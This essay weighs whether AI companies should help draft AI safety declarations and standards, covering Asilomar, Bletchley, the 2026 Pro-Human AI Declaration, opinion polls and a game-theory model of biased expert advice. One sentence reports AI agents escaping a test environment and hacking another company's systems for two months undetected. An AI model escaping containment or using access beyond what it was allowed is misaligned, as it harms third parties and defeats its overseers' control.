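# Should AI companies help write AI safety declarations and standards?

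## The texts in dispute and the ways a company can take part

AI safety declarations and standards are texts about how people should build, test and release AI systems so that the systems do not cause serious harm. They range from a single sentence with a list of names under it to long documents that read like engineering manuals. Charities, professors, governments and AI companies have all written such texts, but they disagree about whether the companies should help write them, since the companies know their own systems best but also stand to lose the most from a strict rule.

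In March 2026 a coalition of civil-society groups (organisations that are neither state nor business) published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which it wrote after excluding AI companies from the process. In September, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were taking the opposite approach and planning their own standards body, without government oversight. All three are frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

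### Five kinds of text

A declaration is a public statement of principles or demands that its signatories endorse. Anyone can write one. It has no legal force of its own, so a signatory who ignores it risks little beyond embarrassment.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. The company writes it, sometimes in negotiation with a government, as with the White House accord of September 2026. It binds only the company that made it. Breaking the promise damages the company's reputation and may have further consequences if the promise misled customers, but a regulator has no safety duty to enforce.

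Technical standards specify in detail how to build, test or manage something. A committee of experts, often including many industry employees, drafts them, and a standards body adopts them. Following a standard is optional until a contract or a law refers to it. Some legal systems then apply a presumption of conformity, under which anyone who follows a recognised standard counts as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise, so the committee has in effect written part of the law.

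A code of practice explains how to meet an existing legal duty, and a regulator may accept it as a way to show compliance. Officials or their appointed drafters usually write it. A company that does not adopt the code still has the duty and must show compliance another way. Any penalty comes from the underlying law.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator or court punishes breaches. Australia announced plans for one in November 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models and to report incidents rapidly, and would back these duties with a new regulator and "significant penalties". The government has not yet published a bill or said which models the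 law would cover.

A text's name is a poor guide to whether it is binding. Australia calls its planned rules "AI Standards", although Parliament would impose them. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes Patrick Lin, a philosopher who helped discuss a set of voluntary principles in 2017, calling that work a "standard-setting exercise".

### Seven things a company can do

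"Taking part" covers at least seven roles, here in rough order of power:

1. Giving evidence: the company tells the drafters what it knows, and leaves.
2. Commenting on drafts: it proposes changes that the drafters may refuse.
3. Holding the pen: it writes the first version and the revisions.
4. Voting or vetoing: it helps to decide which wording survives, or can block wording alone.
5. Funding the process: it pays for the staff, the meetings or the body that maintains the text.
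6. Signing: it puts its name to the result.
7. Policing: it decides whether someone, possibly itself, has broken the rule.

Signing ranks near the top because a company that can credibly refuse to sign can bargain over every clause without sitting on the drafting committee. It has this leverage when a voluntary text needs the main developers' signatures to bind the companies that matter most. When a statement is already finished and doesn't need any particular company's signature, signing is the mildest role after giving evidence.

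Under a hypothetical rule, an outside laboratory must test a new AI model for dangerous abilities, and the developer must wait for the results before releasing it. Larch, an imaginary developer, makes ten releases a year, nine of them updates to an existing model.

As a witness, Larch tells the drafters that its last round of tests took five weeks and that its engineers altered the model in the fourth, so the results were for a version nobody ever used. The drafters improve the rule by adding a clause on late changes. As a commenter, Larch proposes defining "new model" as a model trained from scratch. The drafters reject this after working out that it would exempt nine in ten releases.

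Other roles would give Larch more control over the rule, even though its knowledge and interests would be the same. If Larch writes the first draft, the same definition goes into it, on a page of definitions that few of the other participants read closely. If Larch has a veto, the definition stays even after they notice it. If Larch also enforces the rule, the wording hardly matters, because its own staff decide whether the seventh release of the year was an update.

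### Asilomar, one sentence, and Bletchley

People from AI companies contributed to one of the field's earliest influential texts, which came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher there and now head of Anthropic, along with staff of Google, IBM and Microsoft. The conference programme also lists two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch, on a policy panel. Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, had given the institute $10 million in 2015, GeekWire reported.

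Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were written. The institute's staff drafted a list from existing reports, then revised it after surveying attendees before the meeting. At the conference, small groups revised the list again, sometimes producing competing versions of a principle, and the institute polled all the participants on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

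So the institute drafted the principles, while company employees commented and voted on them alongside academics. If a principle needed 90% support to be included, a bloc of just over a tenth of the voters could have blocked it. The institute's account does not break the votes down by employer, so it is unclear whether any such bloc formed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for safe systems, shared prosperity and cooperation to avoid cutting corners on safety. The ninth principle, which bears directly on the role of companies, describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as stakeholders with "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape its moral implications. No principle names a body that would check the builders' work.

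Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI ethics, had attended the institute's previous conference in 2015 but was not invited to this one. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) pointed out that the list covers transparency only where AI causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system, thought that he or his co-authors could have argued for this at the conference, and refused to sign. They might have been able to, but a good argument would not necessarily have met the 90% bar. His other complaint, that such vague principles leave the public trusting "technology elites" to settle what they mean, is harder to answer.

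Signing did not imply full agreement either. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, told the institute that the principle against assuming limits on future AI "bothers me", because he saw talk of superhuman AI as a distraction from job losses. The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) expresses support for the principles but does not make them a legal duty.

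The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published the second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, in 2023. It consists of one sentence: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, as did the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The center wanted to make it easier to voice such worries and to show how many experts shared them.

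The sentence requires nothing of anyone, so no company can violate it. By contrast, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute the same year called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. By signing the one-sentence statement, the company heads admitted that products like theirs might kill everyone, an admission that sellers rarely make about their products. Lawmakers took note, and a California Assembly analysis quoted the sentence and named the three firms.

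The British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 150 government and industry leaders attended, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to keep deliberating on how to deploy AI safely. Critics questioned who besides governments had been invited and whose concerns had shaped the agenda.

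Eleven organisations attended the summit but still objected, in an open letter, that the discussion dwelt on future dangers and neglected present ones such as discrimination and lost jobs. Many signatories thought the industry had too much influence over the event. Spiked's opinion piece *The public has been shut out of the AI debate* (2023) complained that participants at roundtables praised public involvement after the organisers had already set the agenda without it.

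How much did the companies in fact steer? Scientific American offers a clue from vocabulary: the summit's schedule spoke of "frontier AI", a phrase that echoes the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own watchdog. That is thin evidence. A handy term can spread without anyone pushing it, and Hinton and Bengio, both university professors, share the worry about extinction. (Words do last, though. Australia's plan of 2026 applies to "frontier AI" companies.)

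The industry was also divided, and any process that includes companies will include only some of them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the big firms' readiness to accept rules based on risk "set off red flags" for her, and she argued for rules based on people's rights instead. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed a separate letter defending openness in AI models, when some academics feared that new American rules would favour companies over open-source developers.

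### Three models of drafting

In the independent model, only people outside the industry write the text. Companies may still take part in other ways. For example, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

In the company-led model, the industry writes the text, with or without government approval. When it writes rules for its own members, and usually enforces them as well, this is called self-regulation.

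In a multi-stakeholder process, companies and civil society both have formal seats, usually alongside governments or academics. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the Paris Call, a 2018 text on security in cyberspace, come closest to this model. Suleyman regards it as the ordinary way to make things trustworthy, and in Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident* he refers to standards bodies "that involve the industry, the public, consumer protection, Congress".

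Asilomar fits none of the three well. The attendees were a mixed group, but they came by invitation, and no group was entitled to a seat. The Future of Life Institute has since moved well away from that format. In 2025 it gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to last until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It also published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from which the companies were absent.

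| Text | Author or publisher | Signatories | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Future of Life Institute, with conference attendees | 5,720, company leaders among them | None |
| Pause Giant AI Experiments (2023) | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 | None |
| Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Center for AI Safety | Researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None |
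| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments at the summit | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Future of Life Institute | 106,385 | None |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | Coalition without the AI companies | 908 people and 313 organisations | None |
| Rules of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | None yet | The authority itself, with powers still undefined |
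| Australian AI Standards (planned) | Australian government | Not needed: the law would bind frontier developers anyway | A new regulator, with penalties |

Six of these eight have no enforcer, and the other two do not exist yet.

### Four tests

The first thing to look for in any of these texts is credibility. A text is credible when people who had no hand in it have good reason to believe that its provisions are what safety requires and that its signatories will act on them. Company involvement can make people doubt the provisions but trust more that they will be carried out. What the company says also matters, because a developer is easier to believe when it admits a danger in its own product than when it vouches for its own testing.

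Assessing resistance to capture requires a stricter definition of capture than the usual one. Scientific American uses "regulatory capture" for any situation in which powerful companies have a disproportionate role in shaping policy, and by that measure the participation of many companies is nearly proof. Here the term means that an industry, by its own action, turns a rule or a regulator away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish this, a critic has to show which clause changed, whom the change served and who pushed for it. Published drafts, public comments and recorded votes make such a change visible while others can still reverse it. In the invented case, Larch's definition failed at the comment stage because the drafters could see it in advance and had the power to reject it.

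Participation is fair when the people affected can influence the wording before it is settled. An invitation to the closing session gives them little influence, as the eleven organisations at Bletchley found. Some of the people affected are seldom invited at all. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended the summit, said that its main conversations left out the harms to workers who label data for AI systems. Small and open-source developers should also have a say, since a rule that suits three large companies may be too expensive for anyone else to follow.

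Enforceability depends partly on a text's wording and partly on who has the power to enforce it, because someone other than the company must be able to establish a breach and penalize it. The Asilomar principle that AI systems should be "safe and secure" gives an inspector almost nothing to measure, whereas a rule requiring an outside laboratory to report before release gives her a date to check. She also needs the power to act on a breach. That power depends on the companies' consent if the text is voluntary but not if it is a statute, so the harm of leaving companies out of the drafting depends heavily on the kind of text.

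## Declarations written without the companies

A drafting group is independent of AI companies to the extent that no company can choose its members, change or block its wording, or punish the members for what they write. An independent group need not be neutral. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, already had firm opinions when it convened the drafting group for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, but no AI company could overrule it.

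### The meeting in New Orleans

The invitations came from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute. He held a trial meeting in Manhattan and later gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Nguyen places the meeting in "early January", but late January is almost certainly right, because the institute's own copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and the web page for participants both give the dates as 26–28 January 2026.

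The participants' page, which also carries a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, lists staff of the American Civil Liberties Union and of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It also lists trade unionists, clergy, parents who campaign against online harm to children, and researchers from non-profits that study the dangers of AI. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic attended. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events about AI's effects on society, she had seen corporate views dominate "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities".

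That impression is based on experience, not measurement, but it is plausible. A company can send six people who have read every draft, while a parents' group sends one volunteer who has taken the day off work. The company's view may then prevail even if everyone argues in good faith.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, gave Nguyen a more political reason. He said that since Asilomar, former colleagues had come to run corporations racing to build human-level AI, and that the American government, which could have restrained them, was backing them instead.

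In practice, the organisers excluded the frontier developers and other large technology companies, but not everyone from the industry. The participants' page lists the chief executives of two small AI firms, Conjecture and Servitium AI, and at least two people who had once worked for Google or Meta.

It is harder to establish who wrote the text. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), describes several in-person workshops, a gathering in New Orleans to "ratify" the text, and then a final edit. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that she had helped with the drafting but could not travel to the meeting. In *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson describes the meeting as a participant, on behalf of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which later signed. She reports that Aguirre opened by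 asking for a declaration by the end of the meeting, that participants then discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and personal freedom and privacy, and that the organisers introduced the text at the close.

These accounts are consistent if the institute and a smaller circle prepared a draft that the larger group then discussed and approved. That would give the institute much the same role it had at Asilomar, where its staff also wrote the first list. The preamble, which is the institute's alone, contains the document's most combative phrase, a "race to replace" humans. People who sign the declaration agree only with "the spirit" of the principles that follow the preamble.

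Nguyen reports that 94% of the 90 people present approved even the least popular position in the text, which leaves five or six against it. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, was surprised at how fast people from opposite political camps agreed. The agreement across parties is informative, but Tegmark had chosen the guests, and most of them already worried about AI, although they differed about almost everything else. Nobody from a company whose main product the text would restrict was there to say what a clause would cost or whether it would work.

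### Thirty-three principles

The institute published the declaration on 4 March 2026, with its principles in five parts. (The draft on the participants' page has 34, because one principle appears in two places. That probably explains why Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* counted 34.)

The opening part, on keeping humans in charge, would require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist shutdown. Before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control, overseers with the authority to prohibit it would have to review it, and the text specifies "not industry self-regulation" for this oversight. It also repeats the ban on superintelligence for which the institute gathered signatures in 2025.

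The part on concentration of power opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts for AI corporations and exemptions from oversight. It also says that big changes to work and civic life need democratic support, so neither a government nor a company should impose them by decree.

The principles on "the human experience" deal mostly with children and chatbots. Companies would not be allowed to exploit a child's emotional attachment for gain, and chatbots would be tested before release, as drugs are, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts. AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work would need a label. The principles on liberty would bar AI systems from becoming legal persons and let people have their data deleted, even from training sets.

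The last part is about the companies. Developers would be liable for defects and for overstating what their systems can do. Executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. Two principles bear directly on who should write the rules. One is that "independent safety standards" must govern AI development, and the other is that companies must not have "undue influence" over rules that govern them.

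The word "undue" in that sentence implies that some influence is acceptable. A company could probably testify before a drafting committee without violating the principle, but it could not hold a veto over the committee's text. The declaration therefore does not require every body writing AI rules to exclude the developers, although the organisers excluded them from their own meeting.

### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

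The endorsers at publication included Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute at first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, had signed too. It later corrected the signatory to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

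A few large signatories with members of their own are a better guide to the coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* than the count of 313 organisations. The list of organisations that the institute published beside its opinion poll mixes national unions with many small businesses, including photographers, travel firms and marketing consultants. At least a dozen names appear on it twice. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Heritage Foundation, whose staff were on the New Orleans guest list, are not on it.

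The campaign group Ekō is seeking one million supporters for its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, after which the coalition would deliver the declaration to policymakers and company executives. On the petition page, Ekō accuses "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of infiltrating government, which is harsher than anything in the declaration. The page links to the full text, but visitors agree only to its five headings, and many who endorse "keeping humans in charge" won't have considered whether an executive should go to prison.

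### Other texts from outside the industry

Civil-society groups had made some of the same demands at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, though with less independence, because the British government chose which of them to invite. Seven organisations and five individuals signed the *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wrote that companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require transparency and independent testing, and give regulators power to impose sanctions.

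The signatories of the communique said that research meant to inform policy must be free of industry influence, and that independent evaluators must have access to data and systems on terms set by regulators and researchers. Companies would still supply information, but they would not decide what the evaluators could see. The signatories also conceded that they were "a limited few" who could not capture the views of everyone affected. The New Orleans text has no such caveat, though most of its drafters came from American organisations and its preamble refers to humanity as a whole.

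Later statements made fewer but more specific demands. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 by the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Its signatories included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October and asked only for the ban that the New Orleans text later repeated. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported that it had more than 29,000 signatures soon after publication.

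Some groups base their claim to be heard on their members' standing rather than their numbers. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes a July 2026 assembly of Nobel laureates, hosted by the Vatican, that signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo.

Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, from September 2026, goes further than the others by demanding a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. This would affect products already on sale, whereas the superintelligence statement concerns systems that do not exist yet. A frontier developer could endorse most red lines and keep its business, but it could hardly endorse this moratorium without promising to stop developing frontier AI. Those who make such a demand give up any prospect of the companies' signatures, but they also have no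 reason to soften the wording to get them.

### An executive, some employees and a few donors

Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, signed the New Orleans declaration but had no part in drafting it. The declaration includes a principle headed "No Superintelligence Race". In November 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) had reported on his plan to build superintelligence that serves humanity with a new team, in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

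In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Suleyman says that Microsoft won't continue developing a system that could "run away from us". The declaration would bar everyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, whereas Suleyman's promise lets Microsoft develop it until Microsoft itself judges that the system looks dangerous. He may think that his work fits the "spirit" of the declaration, and that word is vague enough to allow such a reading.

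He signed after the wording was fixed, so his signature does not make the drafting less independent. But it does weaken one reason for trusting the declaration, which is that its signatories will act on it. If an executive can sign a ban on developing superintelligence while his team works towards it, outsiders can infer little about his future conduct from his signature.

In July 2026, employees of AI firms wrote a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which their employers then endorsed. The companies did not write it, but they pay the people who did and can fire them, so it was not independent by the definition above, though writing it may have taken courage. The endorsement could mean that the staff persuaded their managers, or that they had asked for something the managers already wanted. Comparing what each company said and lobbied for before the statement was published with what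 it did afterwards would show which.

Campaign groups may also depend on money from technology. Musk, an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, now owns a frontier developer, xAI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Dawn calls the institute "well funded", and in February 2026 the institute launched an advertising campaign in five American states with a budget of up to $8 million. The Omidyar Network spends money that its founder made at eBay. Its staff were on the guest list, and its chief executive endorsed the declaration.

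The institute's funding does not prove that it is an arm of the technology industry. A donor has much less power over a group that already has the money than over one that needs another donation. The declaration's clauses also do not favour Musk. The liability rules and the superintelligence ban would bind xAI along with everyone else, and Ekō attacks him by name in its petition.

A subtler danger is that even a declaration hostile to the industry can serve one company's interests. A company that has fallen behind its rivals gains from a pause, since the leaders have to stop while it catches up. Musk signed the institute's pause letter and, as Dawn recalls, later created his own laboratory. That doesn't prove he signed for that reason, but it shows why readers of even the most strongly anti-industry statement should be able to find out who paid for it.

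Companies can also put pressure on groups they have never funded. Encode, a non-profit that helped to pass two state laws on AI, is listed among the organisations behind the New Orleans declaration. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to him while he was having dinner with his wife. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, had to decide how hard to push back against a company that she would need to negotiate with for years, according to Qureshi, who interviewed her. The pressure may have backfired, because the episode went viral and brought Encode more attention than it had ever had, but a smaller group without its own lawyer might have gone quiet.

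### Who may speak for the public

The case for letting outsiders write such texts rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle. For AI safety, the argument goes like this:

1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that put their important interests at risk.
2. Decisions about how to build, test and release AI systems put many people at risk who neither build the systems nor profit from them. A child who confides in a chatbot is one of them.
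3. At present these people have little or no say.
4. So the process that sets AI safety rules should give them one.

Few people would reject the first premise outright, though they disagree about how much say a given risk should give people. The third premise is empirical, and Austin (2026) defends it for the United States in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. She argues that a few executives and officials are making the important choices in private meetings, without political accountability. As an example, she quotes OpenAI's head, Altman, who thinks the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. She is less concerned with whether he is right than with who gave him the authority to decide.

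The conclusion that the people at risk should be included does not by itself justify keeping companies out. For that, the New Orleans organisers also need Javorsky's observation that companies, once inside, drown out everyone else. This is a milder charge than the one health officials make against the tobacco industry. If Javorsky is right, a meeting without the companies is a reasonable remedy. But the ground for exclusion disappears if equal numbers of seats, paid time for volunteers and a firm chair would prevent the problem. The organisers have not tried including companies this way with this group, so their own experience can't settle whether those conditions would work.

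Critics can reply that nobody elected the campaign groups either. That objection is weaker against some groups than others. Weingarten leads a union whose members can replace its leaders, and she may have to answer to them for a text she endorses. The Future of Life Institute has no comparable membership. Ekō claims 23 million members worldwide, but joining a campaign list is different from choosing a representative.

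A stronger reply, which holds however representative the groups are, is that an unelected group needs a mandate only to impose a rule, not to ask for one. The 90 people who met in a hotel wrote a list of demands that elected legislators can adopt, amend or reject. The lack of an election would have been a serious defect if they had tried to set binding standards for the world's chatbots. The same reasoning puts a heavier burden on any person, company or campaign group that writes a text that will have force without a vote.

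The companies' defenders can also use the all-affected principle in the companies' favor, because firms and their employees have a great deal at stake in the rules. Suppose four people run a company that makes a reading tutor for deaf children. A duty to test every chatbot as thoroughly as a drug might force the company to close, and the children would lose the tutor. Under the principle, both the company and the children's families should have a say in how the duty is worded.

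Small developers have made a similar complaint about the government. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports the worry that officials are deciding in private who gets a head start. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants the technology overseen by a civilian agency whose work people can see and question. Like the parents' groups, the firms in Nolan's article object that others settle the wording and they find out later.

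So companies should have some say because their interests are affected, but not every company needs an equal say in every discussion. A large developer that stays out of New Orleans can still reach lawmakers and the White House, where six technology companies signed an accord with the president in September 2026, while a four-person firm has no such access. A family's loss of a child also weighs more than a business's loss of a product, because only the product can be replaced. A fair process could let outsiders write the demands and then invite firms, especially small ones, to comment in public before the demands become rules.

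### What voters told the pollsters

Javorsky recognised that a roomful of civil-society groups might not be representative, and told Nguyen that the institute had to test the principles on "real people". It commissioned a survey with the polling firm Tavern Research. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that the survey questioned 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, after the New Orleans meeting and before publication. Voters could therefore say whether they liked the principles, but they did not help to choose them.

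Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main pair, one statement described AI that serves people, with humans in charge, protection for children, strong privacy rights and companies accountable for harm. The other described fast progress without heavy rules, in which safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%. Among them, 73% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 89% of Kamala Harris's chose it.

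The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points. For a simple random sample of 1,004 people it would be about 3.1, so the weighting has probably cost the poll some precision, leaving it about as precise as a random sample of 435. With a gap of 70 points, that hardly matters. The wording matters far more. The winning statement bundles several attractive things together, and a respondent who cared only about children's safety had every reason to choose it. It also mentions no price, such as slower medical research or a dearer product. (The institute's figures are not entirely consistent either. Its press release gives 83% as the highest support for any principle, while its account of the poll gives 85% for people's authority to override AI systems.)

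Two results directly concern the role of companies. Some 77% of respondents agreed that highly autonomous systems need independent oversight and "not just industry self-regulation", and 72% that companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone favours influence that the question calls undue. A voter who agrees may still want engineers from OpenAI to advise the people who write the rules. The published results include no question on whether companies should give evidence, comment on drafts or hold a vote.

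Austin cites two polls from outside the institute with similar results. In a *Wall Street Journal* poll, 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was very high even though the question included a drawback, which the institute's main question did not.

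The figures are not directly comparable, since each pollster asked something different. The 63% includes people who may mainly dislike data centres. The institute's own question, on banning superintelligence until it is safe, found 69% in favour and 9% against, with more than a fifth on neither side. Still, most Americans want rules and want somebody other than the companies in charge of them, and that finding does not depend only on a campaign group's wording. These polls do not show what people outside the United States want.

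### What such a text can do

Weingarten told Nguyen that the declaration could help her union press lawmakers on child safety. The union could put only limited pressure on them by itself, but they would have reason to be nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents joined it. "You start with a statement of principles", she said. A senator will find it harder to dismiss a demand signed by both Bannon and Rice than one that comes only from the other party.

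A broad coalition can also put a subject on the agenda before anyone knows how to write the law. The institute is advertising its message to voters, although as a charity it may not back candidates. Such campaigns sometimes succeed. Beatrice Fihn, who signed the declaration, led one that helped bring about a United Nations treaty against nuclear weapons. It is too early to say whether the declaration has changed any law. Five days after its publication, the institute announced that Florida's governor had told state agencies to work with it on a form for reporting AI harms. This shows that the institute has access to officials, but they were probably discussing the partnership before the declaration came out.

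The declaration is much less use to someone who has to write or enforce a rule. For example, the off-switch must let human operators shut down "powerful" systems "promptly". An inspector would need to know which systems count as powerful, whether promptly means a second or an hour, and what happens if copies of the model are running on other people's computers. The ban on superintelligence requires "strong public buy-in" before anyone may lift it, so a regulator would need to know whether 69% in a poll is enough and who would run the poll.

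Some clauses are closer to usable. The chatbot clause specifies a harm, suicidal thoughts, that researchers can measure before release, and the labelling clause specifies what a company should put on its product. Project Liberty Institute, a non-profit, signed the text but noted that some provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy.

The declaration would have no force even with more detail. It contains no deadline or complaints procedure, and the frontier developers whose conduct it is meant to change have promised nothing. If one of them releases a chatbot without the tests that the signatories want, the signatories can protest, campaign or ask a legislator to act, but they cannot stop the release.

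## What companies know, and whether they must draft for others to learn it

The people who met in New Orleans probably could not have said how fast a developer can shut down a model that is running on thousands of computers. The developer's engineers could probably find out within a day. The best argument for company participation starts from this difference in knowledge:

1. Good safety rules need facts about how models behave, how secure they are and what compliance would cost.
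2. The companies hold those facts.
3. They will share them fully only if they help to draft the rules.
4. So they should help to draft the rules.

Legislators need to know more to write some rules than others. They can ban chatbots that exploit a child's attachment without knowing much about data centres, but to decide sensibly how long a developer must wait for outside tests, they need somebody to tell them how long the tests take, what a rushed test misses and what a week's delay costs.

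AI companies hold only some of the facts. A school counsellor may know more than any developer about how chatbots affect a lonely 14-year-old. Even with their own systems, companies often have records that someone could use to establish the facts, but don't yet know the facts themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had by then been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising.

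The claim that companies share fully only if they draft is the weakest of the premises. A company's engineers may not know which facts matter until they read a clause that would go wrong, but they could read that clause in a draft sent out for comment. Larch, the imaginary developer, was only a witness when it told the drafters that it had altered its model in the middle of a test. A company might well hold facts back as a bargaining chip, but drafting doesn't force it to be candid, because it can write the clause it prefers without disclosing its reasons.

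The argument also holds only if the company's knowledge improves the rule more than the company's self-interest harms it, a premise its defenders tend to leave out. Economists have a simple model of this trade-off.

### Advice from someone with a stake

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what happens when a well-informed person advises someone whose decision affects them both. Suppose that a law will make developers wait for outside tests, and that the right wait is between four and fourteen weeks. On a scale where four weeks is 0 and fourteen weeks is 1, each week is 0.1. The rule-maker thinks every value equally likely, and only Larch knows the right one. Larch wants a wait shorter than the right one by a fixed amount, b, and the rule-maker knows this. The rule-maker's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the right value, so a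 two-week miss is four times as bad as a one-week miss.

Suppose b is 0.05, or half a week. If the rule-maker believed any figure Larch gave, Larch would name one half a week too low. The rule-maker would then learn to add half a week, Larch would take off a full week, and soon its exact figures would be uninformative. Larch can still give honest but vaguer advice by reporting which of a few broad bands contains the right value, because naming the wrong band would shift the rule by more than Larch wants.

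With this b there can be three bands: below about 9.3 weeks, 9.3 to 12.7 weeks, and above 12.7 weeks. The rule-maker sets the wait at the middle of the band Larch names, which is about 6.7, 11 or 13.3 weeks. If the right wait is exactly at the first boundary, Larch would like about 8.8 weeks, which is equally far from 6.7 and 11, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong band. The lowest band is the widest because Larch is least believable when it claims that a short wait is enough.

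In general, honest advice can sort the truth into N bands only if 2N(N-1)b is below 1. The rule-maker's average loss is then 1/(12N²) + b²(N²-1)/3, where the first term is the loss from N equal bands and the second is the loss added because the bands are unequal. For b = 0.05, 2N(N-1)b is 0.6 with three bands and 1.2 with four, so advice can sort the truth into at most three bands. The average loss with three is 0.0159.

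Now suppose b is 0.3, or three weeks. Even two bands are impossible, because the boundary between them would have to lie at 1/2 + 2b, which is fifteen weeks and outside the range. The rule-maker therefore learns nothing from what Larch says about the right wait. It chooses nine weeks, the middle of the range, and has a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, the same as if Larch had not taken part.

### Handing over the pen

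If Larch writes the number itself, it always writes the right value minus b, so the loss is b². For b = 0.05 the loss is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss from advice. For b = 0.3 it is 0.09, slightly more than the loss from guessing, and the two are equal when b is about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision-maker does better by handing control to the expert than by asking for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large compared with her uncertainty.

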